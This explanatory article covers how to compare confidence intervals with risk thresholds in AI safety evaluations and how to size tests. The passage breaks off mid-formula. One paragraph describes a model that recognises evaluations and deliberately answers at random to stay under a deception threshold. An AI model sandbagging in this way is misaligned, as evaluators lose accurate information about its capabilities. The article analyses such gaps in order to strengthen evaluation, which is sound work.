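# Confidence Intervals That Contain a Risk Threshold in AI Safety Evaluations, and When to Collect More Samples

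## Thresholds, measured rates and confidence intervals

An AI safety evaluation tests how often, or how well, an AI model does something that could lead to serious harm, such as explaining how to culture a pathogen, breaking into a computer network or helping a novice plan an attack. Developers run these tests before they release a model and compare the results with a threshold set in advance. If a result reaches or exceeds the threshold, the developer must not release the model without further safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies publicly promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would count as intolerable.

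A test result is an estimate, because testers can try only a sample of the possible prompts, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this variation. If the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, the comparison is easy. If the threshold falls inside the interval, testers can't tell from the result which side the model is on, and somebody has to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or test it further.

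### What the tests measure

The simplest measurement is a harm rate, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer from the model. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks with known solutions that the model gets right. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, lists several benchmarks in its safety framework, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. For an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, testers measure the share of runs in which it completes its task. Each of these figures is a proportion, a count divided by the number of trials. A trial is one independent unit of testing, which here is a prompt, a question or task, or a run.

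Uplift is harder to measure. It is how much better people with the model perform on a harmful task than people without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the test of Meta's Llama 3 before its release. Teams wrote fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack, some with the internet alone and some with the internet and the model, and experts scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. Each person or team counts as one trial, which makes trials expensive, and the result is a difference between two groups, each with its own sampling error.

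### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a developer considers a model too dangerous to release as it stands. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of numerical risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI risk threshold could, for example, cap how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

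Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but they still advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. A tester can run a model 200 times and count the outcomes, but an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on a chain of assumptions about attackers, materials and defences. Sampling theory applies only to the parts of that chain that someone has sampled.

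Other thresholds apply to training compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Regulators use them as a first filter for models that need a closer look. Developers can add up training compute without sampling, so it has no sampling confidence interval.

A limit on a harm rate fits neither definition neatly. It applies to how the model behaves with its safeguards on, not to what the model could do without them or how much damage would follow. This difference has little effect on comparing a threshold with an interval, since a harm rate and a capability score are both proportions, but it matters a good deal when interpreting a pass.

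### Putting a threshold into numbers

Raman and colleagues, at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley, offer some of the most specific figures, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On their proposal a model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of these things, depending on how the testers keep score:

- it raises an attacker's probability of success, given an attempt, by at least 25% in absolute terms;
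- it raises the accuracy, completeness or other technical quality of an attack plan by at least 25% in absolute terms;
- it takes a non-expert halfway to the level of a human expert, provided that this is a gain of at least 10% in absolute terms.

"Absolute" means percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 45% meets the 25% rule, but a rise from 20% to 25% does not, even though it is a 25% relative increase. Under the halfway rule, if novices score 30 out of 100 and experts score 80, the threshold is 55. If experts score only 46, the halfway point is 38, but reaching it doesn't count because the gain is 8 points and the 10-point proviso rules it out.

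Raman and colleagues base these levels on a distinction between "detectable", "substantial" and "severe" increases. The threshold has to be higher than merely detectable, because they do not want to punish developers for running tests sensitive enough to pick up small effects. It has to be lower than severe, which they equate with a novice reaching expert performance, because they want a margin of safety before the dangerous level. The figure of 25% matches a warning line that Anthropic had used for accuracy. It is a judgement, which they call provisional. Nobody has calculated that the danger begins at 25 points rather than 20, but a tester can still compare an interval with it.

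For deception, the same paper gives one threshold in words and another as a number. Under the first, a model is intolerable if it can deceive its evaluators "substantially and persistently" about its capabilities or safety properties. As a rough stand-in, Raman and colleagues propose with less confidence that, unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned, it should not be able to tell an evaluation from real deployment 60% of the time or more, where guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that a model able to recognise a test could deliberately answer at random and stay below 60%. The worded threshold covers that case in principle, but it doesn't specify a quantity that a tester could compute.

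### Thresholds in force in 2026

Most published thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. The clearest exception came from xAI, whose December 2025 framework required that, before deployment, a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized xAI for not specifying whether the 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The rule also didn't specify how many queries the test needed, or whether the measured rate or the top of its confidence interval had to be below 5%.

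The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer contains either number. In it, xAI (2026) promises to judge whether each risk is acceptable with a margin of security, and bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence.

Other developers never published such numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its cyber capability tiers as measurable thresholds but defines each one in words, for example by whether a model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". It does contain figures, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but these define which harms count as severe and don't include a probability of those harms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" by the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. It sets alert thresholds below those levels, which may draw on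 test results, expert assessments and other information. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an organisation that tests AI models, only xAI and Magic stand out for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks.

Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. Critics think such thresholds weaken accountability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers, and tiers defined in words qualify only if "measurable" is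 read loosely.

Some large decisions depend on thresholds defined in words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which involves finding unknown flaws and developing ways to exploit them across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. A confidence interval cannot be compared with "many". It can be compared with the proxy-test scores that OpenAI sets in advance as suggesting a model has reached a new tier, but the older Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical threshold, does not give those scores. The threshold's wording may also change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

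### What a confidence interval means

Suppose, to take an ordinary case, that a developer limits harmful answers to 5%, the figure in xAI's old rule. Testers draw 200 independent prompts, and the model gives 7 harmful answers. The estimated harm rate is 3.5%, and the 95% confidence interval by the Wilson method, explained below, runs from about 1.7% to 7.0%.

The 95% is a property of the method. If the testers repeated the test many times, with 200 fresh prompts each time and the same rule for computing the interval, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the model's true rate. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) call this share the coverage in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, a study of how interval methods behave on 24 medical-imaging tasks, and stress that it has no meaning for a single interval. The range from 1.7% to 7.0% either contains the true rate or does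 not, so it is a mistake, though a very common one, to say the true rate has a 95% probability of being in that range. It is also a mistake to expect 95% of future tests to give a rate in that range. The interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts are drawn, so a badly chosen set of prompts will produce an interval that looks sound but is around the wrong rate.

A Bayesian credible interval does give the probability that the true rate lies within it, which is the statement people want, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes which harm rates seemed likely before the test. With a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 7 in 200 gives a 95% credible interval of about 1.7% to 7.0%, the same as Wilson's to one decimal place, and a probability of about 21% that the true rate is 5% or more. If the analyst instead uses experience with earlier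 models to set a prior that averages 1% and weighs as much as 100 prompts, the same 7 in 200 gives about 1.2% to 4.8%, which excludes the threshold even though no new tests were run. That may be sound reasoning if the earlier models are comparable, but it gives whoever picks the prior a lot of influence over the result. André and colleagues take no side between the two approaches and work with confidence intervals, which are more common and which the US Food and Drug Administration asks for.

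### Intervals for a proportion

Write $x$ for the number of harmful answers, $n$ for the number of prompts and $\hat p = x/n$ for the measured rate. The textbook method, the normal or Wald interval, goes a fixed number of standard errors either way from the estimate, with $z = 1.96$ for 95%:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 7 in 200 this gives 1.0% to 6.0%. The error is calculated from the measured rate, so when a sample happens to contain too few harmful answers, the estimate is too low and the interval is also too narrow. Because the interval is symmetric, its lower limit can fall below zero, which is impossible for a rate. For example, 1 harmful answer in 200 gives −0.5% to 1.5%. A sample with no harmful answers gives an interval of zero width.

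The Wilson interval turns the calculation round. For each candidate value $p$ of the true rate, it takes the standard error that $p$ itself would imply, and keeps $p$ if the measured rate is within $z$ of those standard errors, that is, if $|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

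With 7 in 200, the centre is 4.4% and the half-width is 2.7 points. The interval extends further above the estimate of 3.5% than below it, as it should when the estimate is close to zero.

The Clopper-Pearson interval skips the standard error and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer harmful answers would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more would:

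$$P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025$$

For 7 harmful answers in 200, the upper end of the confidence interval is 7.1%. A model with a true rate exactly at the 5% threshold would give 7 or fewer harmful answers about 21% of the time, so this result would not be unusual for such a model.

The last column of the table shows how often each method's interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 1% and the testers used 200 prompts.

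| Method | 7 in 200 | 1 in 200 | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 1.0% to 6.0% | −0.5% to 1.5% | 86.5% |
| Wilson | 1.7% to 7.0% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 94.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.4% to 7.1% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 98.4% |

The normal interval misses the true rate more than twice as often as a 95% interval should, and nearly all its misses here are dangerous because the whole interval lies below the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval always has at least 95% coverage, but it is wider. The Wilson interval's coverage stays near 95% without a guarantee, which makes it a sensible default unless a regulator needs the guarantee.

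Benchmark scores take the same formulas, if one is willing to treat the questions as a sample from a larger population of similar questions. A model that solves 20 of Cybench's 40 challenges has a Wilson interval of about 35% to 65%. For uplift the errors of both groups enter. With success rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, and rates well away from zero, an approximate interval is

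$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If 18 of 40 people succeed with the model and 10 of 40 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 0 to about 40. The interval contains the Berkeley threshold of 25 points and, just barely, an uplift of zero.

### Where the threshold can fall

An interval can lie wholly below the threshold, lie wholly above it, or contain it. With 200 prompts and a limit of 5%, the Wilson method gives these examples:

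| Harmful answers | Measured rate | 95% interval | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% | wholly below 5% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% | contains 5% |
| 12 | 6.0% | 3.5% to 10.2% | contains 5% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 6.6% to 14.9% | wholly above 5% |

A result is unresolved if its confidence interval contains the threshold, whichever side of the threshold the estimate is on. A developer who looks only at measured rates would pass the model with 7 harmful answers and fail the one with 12, while a developer who requires the interval's upper bound to be below 5% would pass neither. Raman and colleagues mention both rules as options, and advise collecting a larger sample when the interval contains the threshold.

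At this sample size, the unresolved zone is wide, running from 4 to 16 harmful answers, or measured rates of 2% to 8%. A model comes out clearly below the limit only with 3 or fewer harmful answers, and clearly above it only with 17 or more.

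## What to conclude when the interval contains the threshold

If a model gives 7 harmful answers in 200, its true harm rate could be above or below a 5% limit. Its developer still has to release it or hold it back, and needs a rule for making that decision from the estimate and its interval. Raman and colleagues mention two rules for uplift that work just as well for a harm rate. Under the mean rule, a model passes if the measured value is below the threshold. The upper-bound rule also requires the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold. In their view, the choice of rule depends on the statistical approach and the design of the assessment.

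In a footnote, Raman and colleagues advise collecting a larger sample because more data would narrow the range and give a better idea of whether the effect really is below the threshold. This fits the upper-bound rule, since a model whose interval contains the threshold has not passed yet and a larger sample might let it pass. It fits the mean rule less well, because a model with 7 harmful answers in 200 has already passed, and the developer has a reason to test further only if that pass is provisional. The footnote doesn't cover what happens to the model in the meantime, though their advice elsewhere is to "err on the side of safety" when data are limited.

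Both rules compare the result with the risk threshold, whereas an ordinary significance test compares it with zero. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task with a model and 310 succeed, while another 1,000 attempt it without the model and 250 succeed. The uplift is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10. The effect is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but the whole interval is far below the Berkeley threshold of 25 points. Raman and colleagues warn that a significant effect can be small, and they set their threshold above the merely detectable. Their example of a detectable but tolerable effect is a 10% gain on a single dimension, such as accuracy. They still don't want developers to ignore such gains, which may be signs of other dangerous abilities and a reason to investigate further.

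### How often each rule goes wrong

A false clearance occurs when a model passes although its true rate is at or above the threshold, and a false alarm occurs when it fails to pass although its true rate is below the threshold. We can calculate exactly how often each error occurs for a test of 200 independent prompts and a 5% threshold.

Under the mean rule the model passes with 9 or fewer harmful answers. For the upper-bound rule it makes sense to use a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error at the top end, because only an underestimate of the harm rate can lead to a false clearance. By the Clopper-Pearson method this bound is about 4.5% for 4 harmful answers and about 5.2% for 5, so the model passes with 4 or fewer. (With the upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval the cut-off would be 3.)

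The opposite of the upper-bound rule is to count the threshold as crossed only when the lower end of the interval is above it. With a one-sided 95% bound, a model passes with 15 or fewer harmful answers.

| True harm rate | Passes the mean rule (9 or fewer) | Passes the upper-bound rule (4 or fewer) | Passes the lower-bound rule (15 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 92% | 28% | over 99.9% |
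| 5% | 45% | 2.6% | 96% |
| 8% | 4% | 0.03% | 46% |

The mean rule passes a model exactly at the limit about half the time, but fails most models that are well above it. The upper-bound rule almost never passes an intolerable model, but it fails models with a 2% harm rate in about 37% of tests and models with a 3% harm rate in about 72%. The lower-bound rule almost never fails a safe model, but it passes nearly half the models with an 8% harm rate, which is well over the limit.

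### The burden of proof

Given the same data, the three rules disagree only about results in the middle. With 7 harmful answers, the model passes the mean rule and the lower-bound rule but fails the upper-bound rule. With 12, it passes only the lower-bound rule. The choice of rule determines who has to prove their case. The upper-bound rule requires the developer to show that the model is below the limit, so doubt counts against release. The lower-bound rule allows release unless somebody else, perhaps a regulator or an outside evaluator, shows that the model is above the limit. The mean rule gives neither side the benefit of the doubt.

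Raman and colleagues favour what they call affirmative safety, in which developers have to demonstrate safety with evidence and structured arguments instead of waiting for failures to appear. This is hard to reconcile with their treating the mean rule as an equal alternative, because a developer who has shown only that the best estimate is 4.5% has not demonstrated that the rate is below 5%.

The rules also give testers different incentives. In a 20-prompt test, the lower bound doesn't rise above 5% until the model gives 4 harmful answers, so a model with a true rate of 10%, twice the limit, passes the lower-bound rule about 87% of the time. Under that rule, a developer who wants to pass does best with the smallest test that anyone will accept. Under the upper-bound rule, no model can pass a 20-prompt test, because the upper bound is about 14% even with no harmful answers.

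### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Evaluators often apply the lower-bound rule without noticing. They compare people with and without the model, or a new model with an old one, find "no significant difference", and report this as reassuring. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. A non-significant result may therefore mean only that the test had too little power to detect a real difference.

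In the uplift trial in the previous section, for example, 18 of 40 people succeeded with the model and 10 of 40 without it. The interval just contained zero, so a report could truthfully state that the trial found no significant uplift, although the best estimate was 20 points. If the true success rates were 50% and 25%, exactly at the Berkeley threshold, a trial of this size would still give a non-significant result about a third of the time, and one with 20 people in each group would do so more than half the time.

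Comparisons between models on public benchmarks have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the power of several test suites, meaning the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when one exists. AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer comparing two such models would therefore usually find no significant difference, even though one has twice the harm rate.

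Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want uplift studies to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, where researchers worry mostly about reporting effects that don't exist. In uplift studies, the more serious mistake is to miss a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold. They ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they judge the samples in the uplift studies published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta too small. They also want lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because requiring stronger evidence for each effect when a study tests many of them protects against spurious findings but can hide a real danger. When a study finds no significant effect, they want researchers to run an equivalence test before claiming that the model is safe.

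### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test turns the starting assumption around. Write $\Delta$ for the true difference, for example the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it, and $\delta$ for the smallest difference that would matter, which the testers fix beforehand. They begin by assuming that the difference is at least that large in one direction or the other, and the data have to overturn the assumption in both directions:

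$$\text{reject both}\quad \Delta \le -\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta \ge \delta$$

This is the "two one-sided tests" procedure. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Under this procedure, small studies tend to fail because their intervals are wide.

For most safety questions only one direction matters, since nobody objects if a model makes attackers less successful. A non-inferiority test drops the unneeded half. The testers assume $\Delta \ge \delta$ and give that up only if the upper bound is below the margin:

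$$\hat\Delta + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE} < \delta$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference and SE is its standard error. If $\delta$ is the intolerable-risk threshold, this is the same as the upper-bound rule.

The trial with 40 people in each group fails this test because its upper bound is about 37 points, well over 25. Given 10 successes in the group without the model, the trial would have passed only if the group with the model had 13 or fewer. Its uplift is not statistically significant, but whether the result is acceptable remains unresolved. The trial with 1,000 people in each group passes easily, with an upper bound of about 9 points, so its result is acceptable even though its uplift is significantly greater than zero.

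The strictness of the test depends on its margin, and the same result can meet a margin on one scale but miss a margin on another. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, and mention a fivefold gain as a possible value for the smallest effect of concern. A model that raises success from 2% to 10% reaches that level but adds only 8 percentage points, far short of the Berkeley threshold. Raising success from 25% to 50% meets the Berkeley threshold but only doubles performance.

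Safety cases, the structured arguments that developers give for why a system is acceptably safe, are an obvious place for these tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable templates for such arguments. To illustrate statistical reasoning, it describes an organisation that considers a system acceptable for deployment because the system's estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the risk threshold of 0.25. This is the mean rule, and the example gives no interval or sample size. If the score were a simple proportion, 9 failures in 50 trials would give 0.18 with a Wilson interval from about 0.10 to 0.31, which contains the threshold. With 36 failures in 200 trials, the interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.24, which is below the threshold, so the conclusion would hold. The example is only meant as an illustration,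 but it appears directly below a passage that lists clear confidence intervals among the strengths of statistical reasoning.

Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues set a stricter requirement for showing that a new system is no worse than an old one. The difference must be at most $\delta$ with a stated confidence, which is a non-inferiority test. Their template for model updates, however, relies on "no statistically significant degradation compared to prior version", which a developer could satisfy by running a test too small to detect a degradation.

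Their case study shows how much the result depends on the margin. An AI system based on GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders, and the researchers compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic cases. Human pairs were inconsistent in 3.0% of reviews on average and human-AI pairs in 2.8%, against a permitted margin of 5%. If these figures are proportions of 200 independent cases, the difference is −0.2 points with an upper bound of roughly +2.6, so the AI passes with a margin of 5 points but would not pass with a margin of 2. With a margin of 5 points on a baseline of 3%, a system could pass with an inconsistency rate of nearly 8%.

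Comparing a new model with an earlier one adds another problem, because the baseline moves. If each new model is allowed to be up to 2 points worse than the one before, five releases can add up to a 10-point decline without any of them failing. Raman and colleagues see the same danger in uplift studies that compare a new model only with models already available, and call it a slippery slope. A fixed baseline, such as what people can do with an internet search, doesn't drift this way.

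### Guard bands in measurement standards

Laboratories that check voltmeters or motor oil against a specification also get measurements too close to the limit to show whether the item meets it, and they have standard names for the possible responses. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide prepared by a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, includes a diagram of an interval that extends past the permitted limit, labeled "conformity cannot be decided".

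Metrologists call the mean rule simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the user of an item agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. OIML puts the chance of error at up to 50% when the measured value is very close to the limit. But simple acceptance usually requires the measurement to be precise enough. In one of the guide's examples, an instrument passes if its measured error is within the permitted maximum and the uncertainty, taken as two standard errors, is no more than a third of that maximum. A test of 200 prompts would fail a similar condition for a 5% limit, since two standard errors are about 3.1 percentage points, or more than half the limit.

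For more protection, the laboratory moves the pass mark. If $T$ is the limit that the true value must respect, it accepts only items with a measured value below

$$A = T - w$$

where $w$ is the guard band. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written by the international association for laboratory accreditation, describes the guard band as basically a safety factor and lists common widths. A band of two standard errors keeps the probability of a false acceptance below 2.5%, and one of about 1.66 standard errors keeps it below 5%. Six standard errors bring it below one in a million. These figures assume normally distributed measurements and a single limit.

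With 200 prompts and a 5% limit, a band of 1.66 standard errors puts the pass mark at about 2.4%, or 4 harmful answers, which is the same as under the upper-bound rule. A band of six standard errors would be about 9 percentage points wide. That is wider than the limit, so no result from 200 prompts could pass.

The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. In OIML's example, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they should issue a ticket only if it reads about 107 km/h or more. ILAC describes a similar practice in anti-doping tests, where the decision limit is the permitted level plus a guard band. These lower-bound rules seem right when the priority is to avoid punishing an innocent person. But holding back a model for more testing is much milder than a ban from sport, and releasing a model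 whose risk is above the threshold is much worse than missing one speeding driver.

ILAC also describes a report with four possible results instead of two. With the cut-offs from the three rules above, a 200-prompt test would give:

| Harmful answers | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | pass |
| 5 to 9 | conditional pass |
| 10 to 15 | conditional fail |
| 16 or more | fail |

The four categories give a reader more information than a plain pass or fail would. They show that 7 and 12 harmful answers are both uncertain results, and which side of the threshold each estimate is on. They don't determine what happens to the model. The scope of BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, a standard on the same subject, explicitly excludes rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

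ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before measurements begin, because the same result can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. Choosing the rule in advance matters just as much for AI developers. A company that chooses after the test could cite the mean rule if it has 7 harmful answers and the lower-bound rule if it has 12, and either report would seem reasonable on its own.

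### The margin of safety

A guard band allows for measurement error, so it can shrink as the sample grows. A margin of safety is the gap between the threshold and the level at which danger is thought to begin, and it stays the same however many prompts the testers run. Raman and colleagues want a margin of safety because risk estimates are uncertain and testing may miss some of what a model can do. They are especially cautious about models with openly released weights, because a developer can't effectively withdraw the weights after release and users can remove the safeguards by further training.

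Whether a threshold set below the danger level also needs a guard band depends on what that margin was meant to cover. If the danger begins at 8% and the threshold is 5%, the mean rule already stops an 8% model in about 96% of tests, so a developer could argue that a guard band is unnecessary. ILAC partly supports this argument, noting that published limits often have a guard band built in and then need no other. But Raman and colleagues set their margin to cover uncertain risk estimates, weak elicitation and unreliable safeguards. If sampling error uses up part of the margin, less is left for those problems, and nobody has checked whether what remains is enough. A regulator who wants one margin to cover everything can make it larger, but should then also fix a minimum sample size, because smaller samples leave more sampling error for the margin to absorb.

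### Weighing the two errors

The cut-offs so far follow a convention that a 5% chance of error is acceptable, whatever the consequences of the error. OIML notes that anyone who knows the full probability distribution of the true value can calculate the probability that an item meets its specification, even when the interval crosses the limit. For one sample of motor oil in the guide, this probability is 66%. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the engine if the oil is bad and how much it costs to throw away good oil.

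Kaur turns this reasoning into a rule for releasing models. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of deploying an unsafe model and $C_{FP}$ the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. The expected cost of releasing is the probability that the model is unsafe times $C_{FN}$, and the expected cost of waiting is the probability that it is safe times $C_{FP}$. Releasing is the better choice if

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{data}) \times C_{FN} \le P(\text{safe} \mid \text{data}) \times C_{FP}$$

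Dividing both sides by $P(\text{safe} \mid \text{data}) \times C_{FN}$ gives

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{data})} \le \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{L}$$

The left side is the posterior odds (the odds after the test) that the model is unsafe. $L$ is the loss ratio, the harm from deploying an unsafe model divided by the harm from holding back a safe one. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only when these odds are at most 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

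The posterior odds are the prior odds $O_0$, from before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, which is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. So the result has to satisfy

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L \times O_0}$$

As an illustration, suppose that an unsafe model has a harm rate of 5%, a safe one has half that, and the prior odds are even. A test of 200 prompts then gives:

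| Harmful answers | Likelihood ratio | Release justified if the loss ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0055 | 180 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 0.28 |

Seven harmful answers hardly change the odds that the model is safe, which is what an unresolved result means in Bayesian terms. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one (a loss ratio of 100), the developer would need a test with no harmful answers, because a single one lowers the highest acceptable loss ratio to about 88. Even the upper-bound rule is too lax here, since its cut-off of 4 harmful answers is appropriate for a loss ratio of about 10. A model that just passes the mean rule, with 9 harmful answers, should be released only if delaying a safe model is more than three times as bad as releasing an unsafe one, which is hard to believe when the harm has been called intolerable.

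These results depend heavily on the harm rate assumed for a safe model, and just as much on the prior odds. If we define a safe model as one with a harm rate of 1% instead of 2.5%, the likelihood ratio for 7 harmful answers rises from 0.85 to about 27, because a 1% model would very rarely give that many. If we keep the 2.5% rate, a developer whose prior odds of "unsafe" were only 1 to 100 could release the model after 7 harmful answers, even with a loss ratio of 100. The rule still requires judgement, but it expresses that judgement as two numbers, the loss ratio and the prior odds, which other people can inspect and challenge.

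It also matters who chooses those numbers. In laboratory work, ILAC has the people who rely on a certificate specify the decision rule, because they bear the risk if it is wrong. AI developers usually choose their own rule. They bear most of the loss from a delay, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to set the loss ratio too low.

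### The objection to upper-bound rules

Developers reasonably complain that upper-bound rules penalize small tests done in good faith and block safe models. A team of experts may need weeks for a handful of red-team campaigns, and a human trial may have only a few dozen participants. With so few trials, the interval is wide and the model fails however well it behaved. ILAC acknowledges that, in general, larger measurement uncertainty leaves a smaller range of acceptable results, and that any pass-or-fail rule that reduces the consumer's risk increases the producer's.

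The problem gets worse when there are many tests. Suppose a developer tests ten categories of harm with 200 prompts each, and the model must pass every test. If the true rate is 2% in every category, the model would pass all ten only about 1% of the time under the upper-bound rule. If the true rate were 1%, it would still fail at least one test about 41% of the time. A developer could object to this rule by citing Raman and colleagues, who don't want to punish good-faith measurement.

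Their concern, though, is with thresholds set too low, and the upper-bound rule doesn't penalise sensitive testing. If a model's true rate is 3%, increasing the number of prompts from 200 to 1,000 raises its chance of passing from 28% to about 94%. The developer controls the size of the test and can usually improve a safe model's chances by paying for a larger one. Under the lower-bound rule, however, a larger test can only reduce an unsafe model's chance of passing.

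Failing to pass also doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A developer with 7 harmful answers in 200 can publish the interval and add that the test has not settled whether the harm rate is below the threshold. Kaur points out that a laboratory can report an exact upper bound from numbers it already has. Finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts supports the claim that the harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Finding none in a smaller test supports a weaker claim that is just as honest, and this is a problem only if the developer needs the stronger one.

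The reply works less well for studies with human participants. Another 800 automated prompts may be cheap, but another 800 participants in a biology trial are expensive, and for some uplift studies no affordable sample would bring the upper bound below the threshold. In those cases the rule does hold back some safe models. Whether that is acceptable depends on the loss ratio. If missing a dangerous model is only two or three times as bad as delaying a safe one, an upper-bound rule at the 5% level is probably too strict. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, delaying a safe product by a few months does little harm by comparison, and the rule may not be strict enough.

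## How many samples are needed to settle the question

A developer whose model gave 7 harmful answers in 200 can run a larger test, and must decide how large. More prompts will narrow the interval, but the number needed for it to exclude a 5% limit depends on the model's true harm rate, which is unknown. Every sample-size calculation therefore starts from an assumed rate, and a developer can easily choose a convenient one.

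### The formula for one model

The required sample size depends on two harm rates and two error rates. The harm rates are the threshold, $p_0$, and a lower rate, $p_1$, at which the developer would want the model to pass. The error rates are $\alpha$, the acceptable probability of a false clearance when the true harm rate is exactly $p_0$, and $\beta$, the acceptable probability of a false alarm when the true harm rate is $p_1$. The power of the test at $p_1$ is then $1-\beta$.

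If each answer is scored 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, a single score has a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The measured rate over $n$ independent prompts has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. It roughly follows a normal distribution unless $n$ is small or harm is very rare.

Now let $c$ be the pass mark, the measured rate below which the model passes. A model exactly at the threshold should pass with probability $\alpha$, so the pass mark has to lie $z_\alpha$ standard errors below the threshold:

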